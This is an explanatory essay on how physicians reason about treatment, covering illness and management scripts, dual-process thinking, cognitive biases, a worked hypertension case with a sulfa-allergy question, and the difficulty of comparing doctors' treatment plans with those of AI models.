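# How physicians decide on treatment: scripts, mental shortcuts and biases, and what they mean for comparing clinicians with AI

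## Diagnosis, management and the idea of a script

Clinical reasoning, the thinking doctors do about their patients, consists of diagnostic reasoning, which is working out what illness a patient has, and management reasoning, which is deciding what to do for the patient. Management decisions include which treatment to give, whether to order more tests, when to see the patient again and how to use scarce resources. Psychologists and medical educators have studied diagnosis closely since the 1970s but began studying management much later. Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018) set out five differences between the two in a short commentary, *Management reasoning*. A year later, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) reported in *Management Reasoning* that researchers still knew far less about how doctors manage patients than about how they diagnose them.

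A diagnosis is a classification. The doctor labels a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results, and the label is usually either right or wrong. Given enough information, a doctor can make a diagnosis at a single moment, sometimes without meeting the patient, as a pathologist does with a slide. In management, several plans may be reasonable for the same patient, and the doctor has to negotiate the plan, watch what happens and adjust it, often as one member of a team. The plan should also take into account things that should not influence a diagnosis, such as what the patient wants or how far away the hospital is. Cook and colleagues think management is the more complex task for these reasons.

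Diagnosis and management overlap somewhat. Ordering a scan to find out what is wrong is a management decision that serves diagnosis, and a failed treatment may lead the doctor to reconsider the diagnosis.

### One cancer, two plans

The physician Andrew Parsons (2026), in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, asks readers to consider Marcus and Tomás, two 68-year-old men who have just learned that they have early prostate cancer. Both biopsies show a slow-growing tumour that has not spread beyond the prostate. Each man can have surgery or radiation now and accept a risk of incontinence and changes in sexual function, or he can choose active surveillance, which means regular tests and biopsies, with treatment only if the tumour grows. The research does not settle which option is better. In a study that Parsons cites, fewer than 3 in 100 men with early prostate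 cancer died of it within 15 years whichever option they took, though the cancer spread about twice as often with monitoring.

Marcus has no other serious illness, so a slow tumour has time to become dangerous. He cannot bear the thought of an untreated cancer and chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens his life sooner than the tumour does, and he once saw a friend diminished by radiation. He is relieved when his doctor recommends surveillance.

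Both plans are right, and the biopsy doesn't explain either of them. The difference is partly medical. Tomás's heart failure shortens the time in which the tumour could harm him, so he has less to gain from early treatment, and any doctor with his records could work that out. The rest depends on what each man can live with, which is in the records only if somebody asked him and wrote it down. Parsons also chose clear cases. A third man with a healthy heart and a calm temperament could sensibly choose either plan, and two good doctors might well advise him differently.

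### Where scripts come from

Doctors have met most situations before, in practice or in training, so they do not reason through each case from first principles. They hold what they learned in memory as organised pieces of knowledge, which psychologists call scripts. A script lays out how a familiar kind of situation unfolds, with open slots for the details of the case. The idea comes from early work on artificial intelligence.

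In the 1970s Roger Schank, at Yale, was trying to get computers to understand simple stories. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) explains that this is difficult because stories leave so much out. If John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and then complains to the waitress, readers aren't confused, even though the story hasn't mentioned a waitress before. Schank proposed that the word "restaurant" calls up a script with roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving), in which each action makes the next one possible. Each slot in the script restricts what can fill it, and what fills one slot limits what can fill another. If the restaurant is a cafeteria, for example, the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it.

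Schank used the example of a hungry bear to distinguish scripts from plans. A bear that has always lived in one forest, and knows a nest where the bees let it take honey, follows a script and does what it did last time. A bear new to the woods has to make a plan from general knowledge about finding food, getting near it and taking it. Doctors follow scripts for much of an ordinary day and make plans when they meet something unfamiliar.

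Schank and Abelson (1977), in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, then turned the idea into a general account of human knowledge, in which each person acquires hundreds of scripts by living through situations or hearing about them. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people share the same scripts. They asked Stanford undergraduates to list, in order, about 20 things that people generally do in a familiar situation. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal listed 730 actions in total, and all but four were listed by more than one student. The psychologists got this agreement after rewriting their instructions, because students first asked for a completely common, boring story had written interesting stories about boring lectures. Students at one university are also a fairly uniform group, which may have increased the agreement.

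In later experiments, the same team had people read stories that followed a script but skipped some of its steps. The readers tended to remember reading the skipped steps.

### An illness script, taken apart

In the 1970s most researchers thought that excellent doctors had a better problem-solving procedure than others. In 1978 Elstein and colleagues compared outstanding physicians with average ones and found no such procedure. *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996) reports that the two groups did not differ in how early they formed a first hypothesis, how many hypotheses they considered or how many clues they picked up. Experts differed mainly in the quality of their hypotheses. In a 1982 study, doctors who had the correct diagnosis among their first ideas almost always ended up with it, while those who did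 not missed it in about six cases out of seven. Researchers therefore needed to explain how the right idea comes to mind so early, which led them to study how doctors organise their knowledge.

According to *Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015), the computer scientist William Clancey brought the word "script" into medicine in 1983. His example was bacterial infection, which tends to run the same course whatever the organism: the bacteria enter the body, travel to the site of infection, multiply and cause symptoms. In 1984 Feltovich and Barrows gave the illness script its current form, dividing it into enabling conditions, fault and consequences. Enabling conditions are facts about the patient and their circumstances that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, sex, occupation, habits and family history. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body. The consequences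 are the complaints, signs and symptoms that the fault produces.

Gallstones are a good example of a script because its parts are easy to see. *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin, 1988) lists the enabling conditions as being female, over 45 and overweight. The fault is a stone that blocks the flow of bile out of the gallbladder. The consequences are attacks of steady pain in the upper abdomen, often on the right and often after a meal, with nausea. The enabling conditions narrow the faults a doctor will consider. If a 55-year-old woman who is 15 kilograms overweight and a thin young man both have an attack of abdominal pain, the doctor will think of gallstones much sooner for her. Thin young men also get gallstones, but less often.

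*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes how a doctor uses such a script, beginning with activation. The woman comes in with a hand pressed under her ribs and mentions last night's dinner, and the gallstone script comes to the doctor's mind before she has finished the sentence. The doctor retrieves it without effort and may not notice doing so. Along with the script, the doctor gains expectations about things nobody has mentioned yet, such as nausea.

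Next the doctor checks how well the script fits and, if necessary, chooses between competing scripts. A few questions may be enough. But suppose the woman has a fever. A stone alone does not usually cause one, so the doctor also considers a second script, for an infected gallbladder, and looks for findings that would tell the two apart. Lubarsky and colleagues give a similar example, in which a doctor following a migraine script finds a fever and has to consider a brain abscess. Everyday scripts seldom compete like this, since people in a restaurant, for example, rarely doubt where they are. A doctor can rarely be sure at the outset which illness script applies, and Custers and colleagues therefore treat each poorly fitting detail as lowering the doctor's estimate that the script is the right one.

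In the last step, instantiation, the physician fills the script's open slots with the facts of one patient and setting, for example a 55-year-old woman who has had pain since nine last night, has vomited twice and has no fever.

Boshuizen and colleagues recorded a family doctor with four years' experience thinking aloud as he turned over 48 typed cards describing a case. The patient was a 38-year-old unemployed man with a history of depression and alcohol abuse, who had had an attack of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) the year before. The eighth card gave the first symptom, a continuous pain in the upper abdomen that spread to the back. The doctor at once connected it with the earlier attack, the man's mental troubles and the chance that he was still drinking. He said he would think first of the pancreas and the liver, and that cancer was less probable at this age. He had linked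 a single symptom to five enabling conditions. This is only one doctor and one case, but it shows how much a patient's background can shape a doctor's thinking before any examination.

Researchers have used the term "illness script" in slightly different ways. For Feltovich and Barrows, it is something the doctor builds for each patient. Custers and colleagues prefer to think of it as a general structure stored in memory, with slots that hold typical values until the patient's actual facts replace them. Lubarsky and colleagues use the term in much the same way, and this has become the usual sense.

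Those typical values save time, since a doctor who finds that most features fit can assume the rest, but they also distort doctors' memory of cases. Custers (2015) describes a 1980 experiment in which diagnosticians often "recognised" typical symptoms of the disease that the case description had not mentioned, just as Bower's readers remembered steps that the story had skipped. In a 1990 study, paediatricians had trouble recalling former patients' actual symptoms and filled in those they presumed a child with that disease would have had. They were better at remembering features that had departed from the script and had mattered for diagnosis or treatment at the time.

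On this definition, an illness script ends with the symptoms, so it would lead a doctor to the diagnosis that Marcus and Tomás share but not to a choice of treatment. The management script, which covers what to do for the patient, is a newer idea.

### Type 1 and Type 2 thinking

Recognising gallstones at a glance and puzzling over an unexplained fever feel different, and many psychologists think they are different kinds of thinking. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines Type 1 thinking as thinking that runs automatically once triggered and does not need working memory, the small store in which people keep information while using it. Type 2 thinking uses working memory and lets people think hypothetically, which means supposing that something is so, keeping that supposition separate from what they believe, and following it through. In this account,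 Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which the person may or may not then examine with Type 2 thinking.

Evans and Stanovich deliberately leave speed out of the definition. Type 1 thinking is usually fast and Type 2 usually slow, but a fast answer does not prove that the thinking was Type 1. They also reject the popular belief that bias always comes from Type 1 thinking and that Type 2 thinking always gives the right answer. A doctor can recognise gallstones correctly in seconds, or reason slowly and carefully from a false premise to a bad plan. Evans and Stanovich no longer use the familiar labels System 1 and System 2, because these suggest two single systems in the brain, whereas Type 1 thinking covers many systems.

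Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that two-process theories are unclear and rest on weak evidence. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that people follow rules in both intuitive and deliberate judgment, so one kind of process can explain both. Evans and Stanovich agree that definitions have multiplied and that the features usually listed (fast, unconscious, associative and so on) do not reliably occur together, but they still distinguish the two types by working memory and hypothetical thought. The dispute matters for medicine when a researcher times doctors' decisions and labels the quick ones Type 1. Even Evans and Stanovich's theory does not support that inference, because it does not define the types by speed.

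A script is stored knowledge that a doctor can use in both fast and slow thinking. Lubarsky and colleagues suggest that when a patient closely fits a script, the doctor interprets the case quickly and with little effort. When something does not fit, the doctor slows down and reasons through the case using the same scripts.

### Heuristics, biases and the need for a standard

A heuristic is a shortcut that reaches a decision using only part of the available information. The modern study of heuristics goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which compared heuristics with the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works fairly well, because more distant objects in a scene do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. The predictable direction of these errors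 distinguishes a cognitive bias from an ordinary mistake. A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgment.

Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics, which they thought "highly economical and usually effective". In representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles the category. In availability, they judge something as more likely because an example comes easily to mind. In the third, people estimate a number by starting from one they already have and adjusting it, but they tend to adjust too little, an error known as anchoring. Later writers on medicine use "anchoring" more loosely to mean staying too close to the first information received, whether or not it is a number.

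One of the experiments they report shows exactly how a researcher identifies a bias. Participants read short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn from a group of 100 professionals, and judged how likely each was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives the odds that a person is an engineer after one has read the sketch:

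odds after reading = (how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer) × (engineers ÷ lawyers in the group)

The first factor can't be known exactly, but it is the same for both groups because they read the same sketch. It therefore cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's, leaving 70/30 divided by 30/70, or about 5.44. For any sketch, then, the odds in the first condition should be more than five times the odds in the second. Participants gave practically the same answers in both conditions. Even when a sketch contained nothing useful (a man of 30, married, able and well liked), they put the chance at one half, whichever mixture they had heard about.

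A doctor who matches symptoms to a disease but forgets how rare it is in similar patients makes the same mistake. The enabling conditions in an illness script offer some protection, since a patient's age, sex and habits help the doctor judge how common the disease is among such patients.

Tversky and Kahneman could call those answers biased without knowing which of the people were engineers, because the rule fixed how far apart the two sets of answers should have been. Without some standard, they could not have identified a bias. A diagnosis can usually be checked against a biopsy or the later course of the illness, but management often has no agreed standard. If a doctor steers most men with early prostate cancer towards surgery, that might be a bias towards action. Counting the operations cannot establish this, because surgery was a defensible choice for each man.

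A researcher who wants to show bias in management therefore needs a standard. Sometimes the profession has agreed on one, such as a blood pressure above which doctors should start treatment. If it hasn't, the researcher can look for inconsistency, as Tversky and Kahneman did. For example, a doctor might recommend surveillance on Monday, hear on Wednesday that another patient's cancer has spread, and on Thursday recommend surgery to a man whose health and wishes are just like those of Monday's patient. Wednesday's news probably had too much influence, and we can see this without deciding which recommendation was better. There is still some room for argument, since one bad outcome is evidence, though very little.

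The lack of a standard also complicates the comparison of doctors with AI. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is trained on enormous amounts of text, including medical literature, to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions. Researchers compare LLMs with doctors because the models have become very good at diagnosis. In a trial reported by the University of Virginia School of Medicine, ChatGPT by itself was more accurate than doctors, including doctors who could use it. Parsons cites a study from April 2026 in which o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed experienced doctors on real emergency patients. In those studies, researchers could check each answer against a known diagnosis. To mark a treatment plan for Marcus, whether a doctor or a model wrote it, they would first have to agree on which plans are acceptable and how much his dread of waiting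 should count.

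## What a management script contains and how it is used

A doctor who has used an illness script to recognise high blood pressure still has to decide what to do about it. In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) proposed that doctors use a second kind of stored knowledge for this decision, called a management script. They define it as a ready-made mental structure that connects treatment options with the clinician's tasks, in a temporal or logical order, so that the clinician can reach a sensible plan.

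A management script is separate from the plan it leads to. Cook and colleagues describe the illness script as a destination, because choosing the one that best fits a patient is more or less the same as making the diagnosis. They describe the management script as a pathway to the plan. Two doctors could follow the same script for new high blood pressure and reach different plans because their patients gave different answers along the way. An illness script describes how the patient became ill, while a management script covers what the doctor will do in the next ten minutes and over the following months. The management script is therefore more like Schank's restaurant script, with its roles and ordered actions, than the illness script is.

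This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Illness scripts also look ahead, because the findings a doctor expects affect what the doctor asks next. Cook and colleagues also concede that a highly developed management script may sometimes lead by default to one plan.

### Six components and one patient

Cook and colleagues divide the management script into six components. The problem is usually a diagnosis, together with medical facts such as its severity and the patient's other illnesses and allergies, but it can also be a practical question, such as how to arrange dialysis for a patient who is travelling. The management options are drugs, other treatments, tests and referrals, each with its benefits, costs, side effects and follow-up. Preferences, values and constraints are the non-medical matters that affect the choice. They include the doctor's as well as the patient's. For example, the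 doctor may be short of time, or an insurer may refuse to pay. Education needs are what the patient has to learn before, during and after the decision. Interactions are the doctor's dealings with the patient, colleagues, the computer and the health system. Encounter flow is the order and timing of all this.

Their worked example is a hypothetical 44-year-old man with newly diagnosed hypertension (high blood pressure), obesity, impaired fasting glucose (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes) and an allergy to "sulfa" drugs. His doctor is fairly experienced and sees someone like him every week. Partway into the visit, the script looks like this:

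| Component | What the doctor knows or intends | What the doctor assumes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | New hypertension, obesity, impaired fasting glucose, sulfa allergy | | Does he have oedema (swelling from fluid)? Is his potassium normal, high or low? |
| Options | Hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril and amlodipine are the leading drugs; diet, exercise and weight loss are essential | | Does his way of life need no change, small changes or large ones? |
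| Preferences, values, constraints | He understands that hypertension needs treatment; a nurse can teach him about diet and monitoring; the doctor is running late | He wants a drug, will take it daily, can afford $10 a month and can come back | Would he like to try lifestyle changes a little longer first? |
| Education needs | Explain the condition, then the options, then the next steps | | Has he understood? Can he check his own blood pressure? |
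| Interactions | Look up his potassium, invite him to share the decision, send the prescription by computer | | Does he want to use a decision aid (a tool that lays out the choices)? |
| Encounter flow | Explain, pause, discuss lifestyle, discuss drugs, agree on one, pause; nurse in two weeks, doctor in two months | The drug will probably be hydrochlorothiazide | Use the decision aid or skip it? |

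The third column lists assumptions that the doctor would not typically check. Most are reasonable, and checking them all would take too long. But one is that the man wants a drug, although the doctor also means to ask whether he would prefer to wait. If the doctor is running late and forgets to ask, the choice of treatment will rest on that assumption.

The example also leaves out the man's blood pressure reading, which is important under current advice. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 US guideline, an adult whose average pressure is at least 130/80 but whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is below 7.5% should start a drug only if the pressure stays that high through three to six months of lifestyle changes. For stage 2 hypertension, which Patient Care Online (2025) gives as 140/90 or higher, the guideline favours starting with two drugs,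 ideally in one pill, as the 2017 version did. Depending on his reading, the man may therefore need no drug yet, or two. The doctor's script ends with one, which could still be right for a man whose pressure is under 140/90 but whose risk is higher. An experienced doctor would have the reading on the screen, so the script can leave it unstated.

### From activation to revision

When the doctor reads "new hypertension", several scripts come to mind at once. Cook and colleagues call this activation, as with illness scripts, and think it is probably unconscious. The scripts might cover hypertension in a patient with no other illness, hypertension in a patient with diabetes, a low-sodium diet and a search for hidden causes of the high pressure. The scripts that come to mind depend on those the doctor has stored. A beginning medical student may have only a general script for starting a medicine.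 A family doctor may have one for new hypertension, and a hypertension specialist may have separate ones for patients with diabetes, kidney failure and sleep apnoea.

The doctor then chooses the script most likely to lead efficiently to a good plan, probably by matching this patient with earlier ones. The 44-year-old's blood sugar puts him somewhere between the patient with no other illness and the patient with diabetes. A doctor who often sees such men may choose without noticing, but one who rarely sees them may have to think about it.

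When applying the script to this man (instantiation), the doctor chooses one of its branches and relies partly on assumptions about him. Some slots are filled later, and others never are. If the record shows low potassium, for example, the doctor should reconsider hydrochlorothiazide, because the drug makes the kidneys excrete more potassium. A specific script is quicker to use than a general one because it leaves the doctor less to fill in, but it fits fewer patients.

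Once the doctor starts talking to the patient, the visit often departs from the script. Cook and colleagues classify these departures using a list from Schank and his collaborator Robert Abelson. A distraction brings in another script, as when a test result suggests an overactive thyroid. An obstacle blocks the next step, as when the preferred drug costs too much. In an error, the doctor carries out a step badly, perhaps by passing over something the patient feels strongly about. Some situations are so unfamiliar that the doctor has no script for them. The doctor can deal with many of these problems by putting new information into a slot, but a distraction or a larger problem requires going back to activate, select and fill in another script.

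In this account, doctors usually produce the first script and fill it in with Type 1 thinking, then shift gradually to Type 2 thinking as they revise it. Each round of changes involves more deliberate and hypothetical reasoning, such as imagining how the man would get on with one drug before proposing another. Doctors can also plan some Type 2 thinking in advance. A doctor may give a 40-second explanation by rote, stop to ask whether the patient has followed it, think about the answer and then return to the rote explanation. Cook and colleagues compare the process to a flight in which the autopilot handles most of a familiar route, but the pilot has to take over in a storm and occasionally needs a new destination.

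Some of the same researchers had suggested in 2019 that management might be inherently more analytic than diagnosis. They still think it nearly always involves some Type 2 thinking, but the script model implies that a doctor with a large stock of detailed scripts could do much of the work with little effort.

The visit ends when the plan is good enough to carry out. Cook and colleagues distinguish three scopes of script. The widest, the strategy script, continues after the visit and covers later tests, messages between doctor and nurse, and what to do if the patient stops taking his tablets.

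### The sulfa allergy

The "sulfa" allergy in the example should have raised a concern about hydrochlorothiazide, a thiazide diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water). A "sulfa" allergy usually means a past reaction to a sulfonamide antibiotic, and hydrochlorothiazide is also chemically a sulfonamide. The current US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *Hydrochlorothiazide Tablets, USP* (2026), lists hypersensitivity to "other sulfonamide-derived drugs" as a contraindication (a reason not to prescribe the drug).

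In the example, the doctor has noted the allergy under the problem, but it affects nothing else. Hydrochlorothiazide is still first on the drug list, with exceptions only for oedema and abnormal potassium, and the doctor still expects to prescribe it, even though the label rules it out for patients with this allergy. In Schank's restaurant script, what filled one slot limited what could fill another, but here the allergy does not limit the choice of drug. Cook and colleagues do not comment on the conflict between the allergy and the drug.

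The label is probably too cautious. *Can my patient with a ‘sulfa allergy’ receive celecoxib* (2025), a review in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, concludes that doctors do not need to withhold thiazides from these patients, because the immune system reacts mainly to the antibiotic's arylamine group, which the diuretics lack. *Prescribing carbonic anhydrase inhibitors to patients with “sulfa” antibiotics allergy* traces the original worry to a 1955 report of a patient who fell ill after taking a related diuretic, and whose symptoms may have come from worsening heart failure.

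Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2003), in *Absence of Cross-Reactivity between Sulfonamide Antibiotics and Sulfonamide Nonantibiotics*, tested the worry about cross-reactivity using the records of British general practices. They studied about 20,000 people who had taken a sulfonamide antibiotic and, at least 60 days later, a nonantibiotic sulfonamide such as a thiazide. Of the 969 who had apparently reacted to the antibiotic, 9.9% had an allergic reaction within 30 days of the later drug, compared with 1.6% of those who had not. After adjustment for asthma and a few other factors, the odds were 2.8 times as high.

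That support for the label weakens when the result is compared with the one for penicillin, which is not a sulfonamide. People who had reacted to a sulfonamide antibiotic had 3.9 times the odds of reacting to penicillin. The non-antibiotic sulfonamide caused reactions in 14.6% of people who had previously reacted to penicillin, but in only 9.1% of those who had reacted to a sulfonamide antibiotic. Strom and colleagues concluded that some people are prone to drug reactions in general. Their data are crude, since asthma accounted for 70% of the reactions they counted, and a stricter definition left only 19 reactions. But the review that traced the 1955 report describes a small experiment that also counts against the label. Skin tests and supervised doses showed no cross-reaction in 28 patients with a history of reacting to sulfonamide antibiotics.

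So the doctor could defend hydrochlorothiazide, although it may not be the best choice. SPS's *Choosing medicines in sulfonamide hypersensitivity*, which advises Britain's National Health Service, states that cross-reaction is not expected but that a suitable non-sulfonamide may still be preferable. The doctor's list already has two non-sulfonamides, lisinopril and amlodipine, both from first-line classes.

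His blood sugar is arguably a better reason to hesitate than his allergy. The hydrochlorothiazide label warns that thiazides can raise blood sugar and reveal latent diabetes, and *Comparison of single and combination diuretics on glucose tolerance (PATHWAY-3)* started from an association between thiazides and diabetes. But *Blood pressure lowering and risk of new-onset type 2 diabetes* pooled 19 trials with about 146,000 participants and found an 11% lower risk of new diabetes for each 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers). That supports treating the man's blood pressure, but it doesn't favor a thiazide over another drug that lowers it equally well.

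A doctor who had weighed all this and one who had forgotten the allergy would both have prescribed hydrochlorothiazide, so someone who saw only the prescription couldn't tell them apart.

### What went wrong in the videos

In November 2020, four of the researchers each watched ten short clips in which a resident (a doctor in specialist training) counselled a patient at a follow-up visit. They had not been looking for scripts, but in nearly every clip the doctor went through a coherent sequence of talk and action that seemed prepared. This suggested the idea of a management script.

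One way a management script can fail is premature closure, which means settling on a treatment before finding out enough. Cook and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reflexively chose hydrochlorothiazide for a patient with new hypertension. The doctor in their worked example expects to prescribe the same drug, but as a sensible default. The difference is whether the doctor would change course because of a low potassium result or an objection from the patient.

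In one of the least effective visits, the doctor explained fluently why treatment was needed, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without the patient having said a word. In another clip, a patient described her lifestyle changes in detail, and the doctor then asked whether she had made any. Other doctors repeated a guideline without seeming to understand the reasons for it, or assumed that a patient cared more about a drug's effectiveness than its side effects. Many slowed down only when the patient interrupted, and one did not slow down even when asked directly.

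Cook and colleagues derived four aspects of a script's quality from these differences: content, sequence, flexibility and fluency. Content includes knowledge of the disease and of how things get done locally. Fluency is the hardest to judge. Patients seemed to trust doctors who spoke smoothly and without repetition, which suggested experience with the problem, but the doctor who never let the patient speak was also very fluent. The better doctors also knew when to pause, for instance after saying something confusing or before a decision that needed the patient's view.

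Cook and colleagues suggest that a doctor's failure may come from a poor script, a good script with the wrong details filled in, or a gap in knowledge. Any of these could produce the same bad conversation, so the videos don't show why the doctor failed.

### A menu or a pathway

Two years earlier, Andrew Parsons, who described Marcus and Tomás, had proposed a different kind of management script with two colleagues. In the Academic Medicine Blog's *The Management Script in Action*, he and Thilan Wijesekera compare the script to a menu from which the doctor chooses tests and treatments. To help students write the menu, they teach the mnemonic LIPS M&M, which stands for laboratory studies, imaging, procedures, specialists, medications and monitoring.

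Parsons and Wijesekera give the example of an intern looking after a 75-year-old librarian with a sudden kidney injury, probably caused by too little fluid in the body and a blocked flow of urine. The intern proposes intravenous fluids, a catheter and a blood test, but then runs out of ideas. When asked to go through the categories, the intern adds urine tests, an ultrasound scan, a drug for the patient's enlarged prostate and a possible referral to a kidney specialist. When asked about monitoring, the intern plans to track the patient's weight and fluid intake and output. The intern already knew all this but needed the list of categories to recall it. Parsons and Wijesekera say the hard step comes next, when the intern chooses among the options in light of the patient's goals, values and other illnesses.

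Cook and colleagues think their model differs substantively from the earlier one. As they read the earlier model, activating the script leads directly to a choice among options. In their own model, the doctor activates a script, selects it, fills it in and then follows it through a series of tasks in which the options come up more than once. The doctor who delivered the monologue, for example, had a drug and a follow-up appointment and might have done passably on LIPS M&M. In Cook and colleagues' terms, though, the script was bad because it had no place for the patient to speak.

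Some of this dispute is about what the word "script" should cover. Parsons and Wijesekera also want the doctor to consult the patient, but only when choosing from the menu, after it is complete. The substantive question is whether doctors store the conversation and the options together, as one piece of knowledge. If they do, teaching longer lists of options will not produce better conversations. The menu is easier to teach and to mark, since an examiner can count the items. Parsons and Wijesekera report that it works best for beginners, but they base this on their teaching experience, not on a trial.

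Another team had meanwhile used the term "therapy scripts" in a study of how doctors choose antibiotics and similar drugs. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a review on the teaching of prescribing, later described a therapy script using the six components of Cook and colleagues' broader model. This shows that educators find the components useful, but it isn't evidence that doctors' knowledge takes that form.

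### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the six components is thin. The ten clips lasted between 45 seconds and seven minutes and came from a 2006 study that used them to train examiners. They covered five conditions (hypertension, high cholesterol, fibromyalgia, diabetes and thyroid cancer), with one poor and one superior performance for each. Actors or trained stand-ins played the patients, the makers had coached the doctors to do well or badly, and four of the clips followed a written dialogue. Coherent, prepared-looking talk is therefore less surprising than it would be in unstaged consultations. Cook and colleagues point out that they did not write the dialogue themselves, which removes one source of bias but doesn't make the scenes more like an ordinary clinic.

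The four observers had developed the framework they were applying, and they acknowledge a risk of confirmation bias. They found it hard to separate their observations from their conclusions, so they published a refined summary instead of their raw notes. They agreed on every concept, but only after more than 12 hours of discussion, which is weaker evidence than independent agreement. They also say that some of their insights could have come from theory alone.

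The researchers' account of Type 1 and Type 2 thinking is weaker still, because they had hoped to observe it and could not. Their coding form asked where the reasoning was "automatic, fast" and where it was "deliberate, effortful, and slow", but they then realised that a slow series of questions might be routine and a quick conversation might involve a string of deliberate choices. Evans and Stanovich's definition implies this same problem with timing decisions. The gradual shift to Type 2 thinking during revision is therefore a hypothesis drawn from research on diagnosis, and the videos neither support nor contradict it.

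Two further papers from largely the same team add no new cases. In a companion analysis of the same ten clips, Cook and colleagues listed 12 features of management reasoning, including the script, forecasting how the patient will fare, and acting as the patient's teacher and "salesperson". They arranged the process in four steps: filling in a script, identifying options while starting to teach the patient, deciding together, and monitoring and adjusting. They also concluded that doctor and patient build the reasoning together. If so, a script in one person's memory can explain only part of it. In *Assessment of management reasoning* (2025), Cook, Durning and colleagues went back to ten staged videos to examine how examiners might test these skills.

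Evidence from real practice began to appear in 2026. For *How postgraduate medical trainees conceptualise management reasoning* (2026), Parsons, Morris and colleagues held focus groups with 28 senior trainees at two US medical centres. The trainees described four core components: a working diagnosis, a set of options, fitting these to the context, and monitoring or follow-up. The first three correspond roughly to the problem, options and preferences in Cook and colleagues' list, which includes monitoring under options. The trainees' core components do not include teaching the patient or the order of the visit, though they also described others that they used as needed. They emphasised uncertainty and risk far more than Cook and colleagues' list does. These are trainees' descriptions of their own thinking, and people cannot easily report what they do automatically. *Learning to manage* (Parsons,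 Bryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees in the same focus groups said they had moved from relying rigidly on guidelines towards fitting plans to patients.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is a study of trainees who struggled with management. Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, interviewed 20 people who run US training programmes about 15 trainees who had needed extra help. Some trainees could reach a diagnosis but could not turn it into a plan, a pattern the researchers call "limited management scripts". One thought a patient was short of fluid but proposed continuing the drug that was removing it. Others had a plan but kept to it when the patient got worse, which the researchers call "can't change course". One would expect both failures if doctors store scripts and then have to revise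 them. But the interviews relied on supervisors' memories, and the researchers used script theory to interpret them. Steven Durning, who helped to write the 2022 paper, is also an author of all three 2026 studies.

A memory experiment like those on illness scripts could provide independent evidence for management scripts. After a consultation, researchers would ask doctors which questions they had asked the patient. If doctors store the conversation as part of the script, the doctor whose clinic ran late should sometimes remember asking the 44-year-old whether he wanted to wait, even though there was no time to ask.

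## How experience and setting change a doctor's scripts

The trainees moved from following guidelines towards fitting plans to each patient, and a similar change occurs in diagnosis. Psychologists have studied the change in diagnosis for about four decades, mostly by having students and experienced doctors work through the same cases and explain them.

### From causal chains to remembered patients

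In *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, Schmidt and Mamede (2020) describe how medical knowledge changes in stages. In their first years, students build causal networks, chains of cause and effect learned from physiology and pathology. They cannot yet see a group of symptoms as a pattern, so they explain each symptom separately, with a lot of effort. Once they start working on clinical problems, they go over the same chains repeatedly and begin to skip the intermediate steps, until one concept stands for a whole chain. Schmidt and Boshuizen, who developed this account, call the process knowledge encapsulation.

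In one experiment, students and experts explained the case of a patient with endocarditis (an infection of the heart's inner lining) and sepsis (the body's dangerous reaction to an infection). The students reasoned step by step from a contaminated syringe to the symptoms, while the experts covered most of those steps with the single concept "sepsis". Because experts skip so many steps, students often recall more of a case than experts do. Experts still know the science, and indirect tests suggest that they use it without noticing. In other experiments, students who had learned why a disease produces its symptoms later diagnosed it more accurately than students who had learned only the symptoms.

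Encapsulation is harder to see in what students write. Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *‘Tell me what you know’*, gave students at seven Brazilian medical schools five minutes per disease to type everything they knew about two diseases. For heart attacks, the median number of correct ideas rose from 8 in the first year to 18 in the fifth, and students grouped their ideas better. But students in every year seldom used compressed terms such as "atherosclerosis" (the build-up of fatty plaque in the arteries), although the team had expected these to increase during the clinical years. This is only weak evidence against encapsulation, because two raters barely agreed on which ideas about heart attacks counted as compressed, about one in eight invited students took part, and students asked to type everything they know have good reason to spell things out.

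Doctors' knowledge changes again as they see more patients. They reorganise their compressed concepts into general illness scripts and also keep memories of individual patients. In one study, doctors diagnosed a skin condition more accurately if they had recently seen a similar case. But such memories can also mislead, because in another study a resemblance to an earlier patient affected the diagnosis even when it was irrelevant, such as having the same occupation.

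Every doctor sees different patients, so no two have quite the same scripts. Lubarsky and colleagues think this is why experts often approach similar problems differently.

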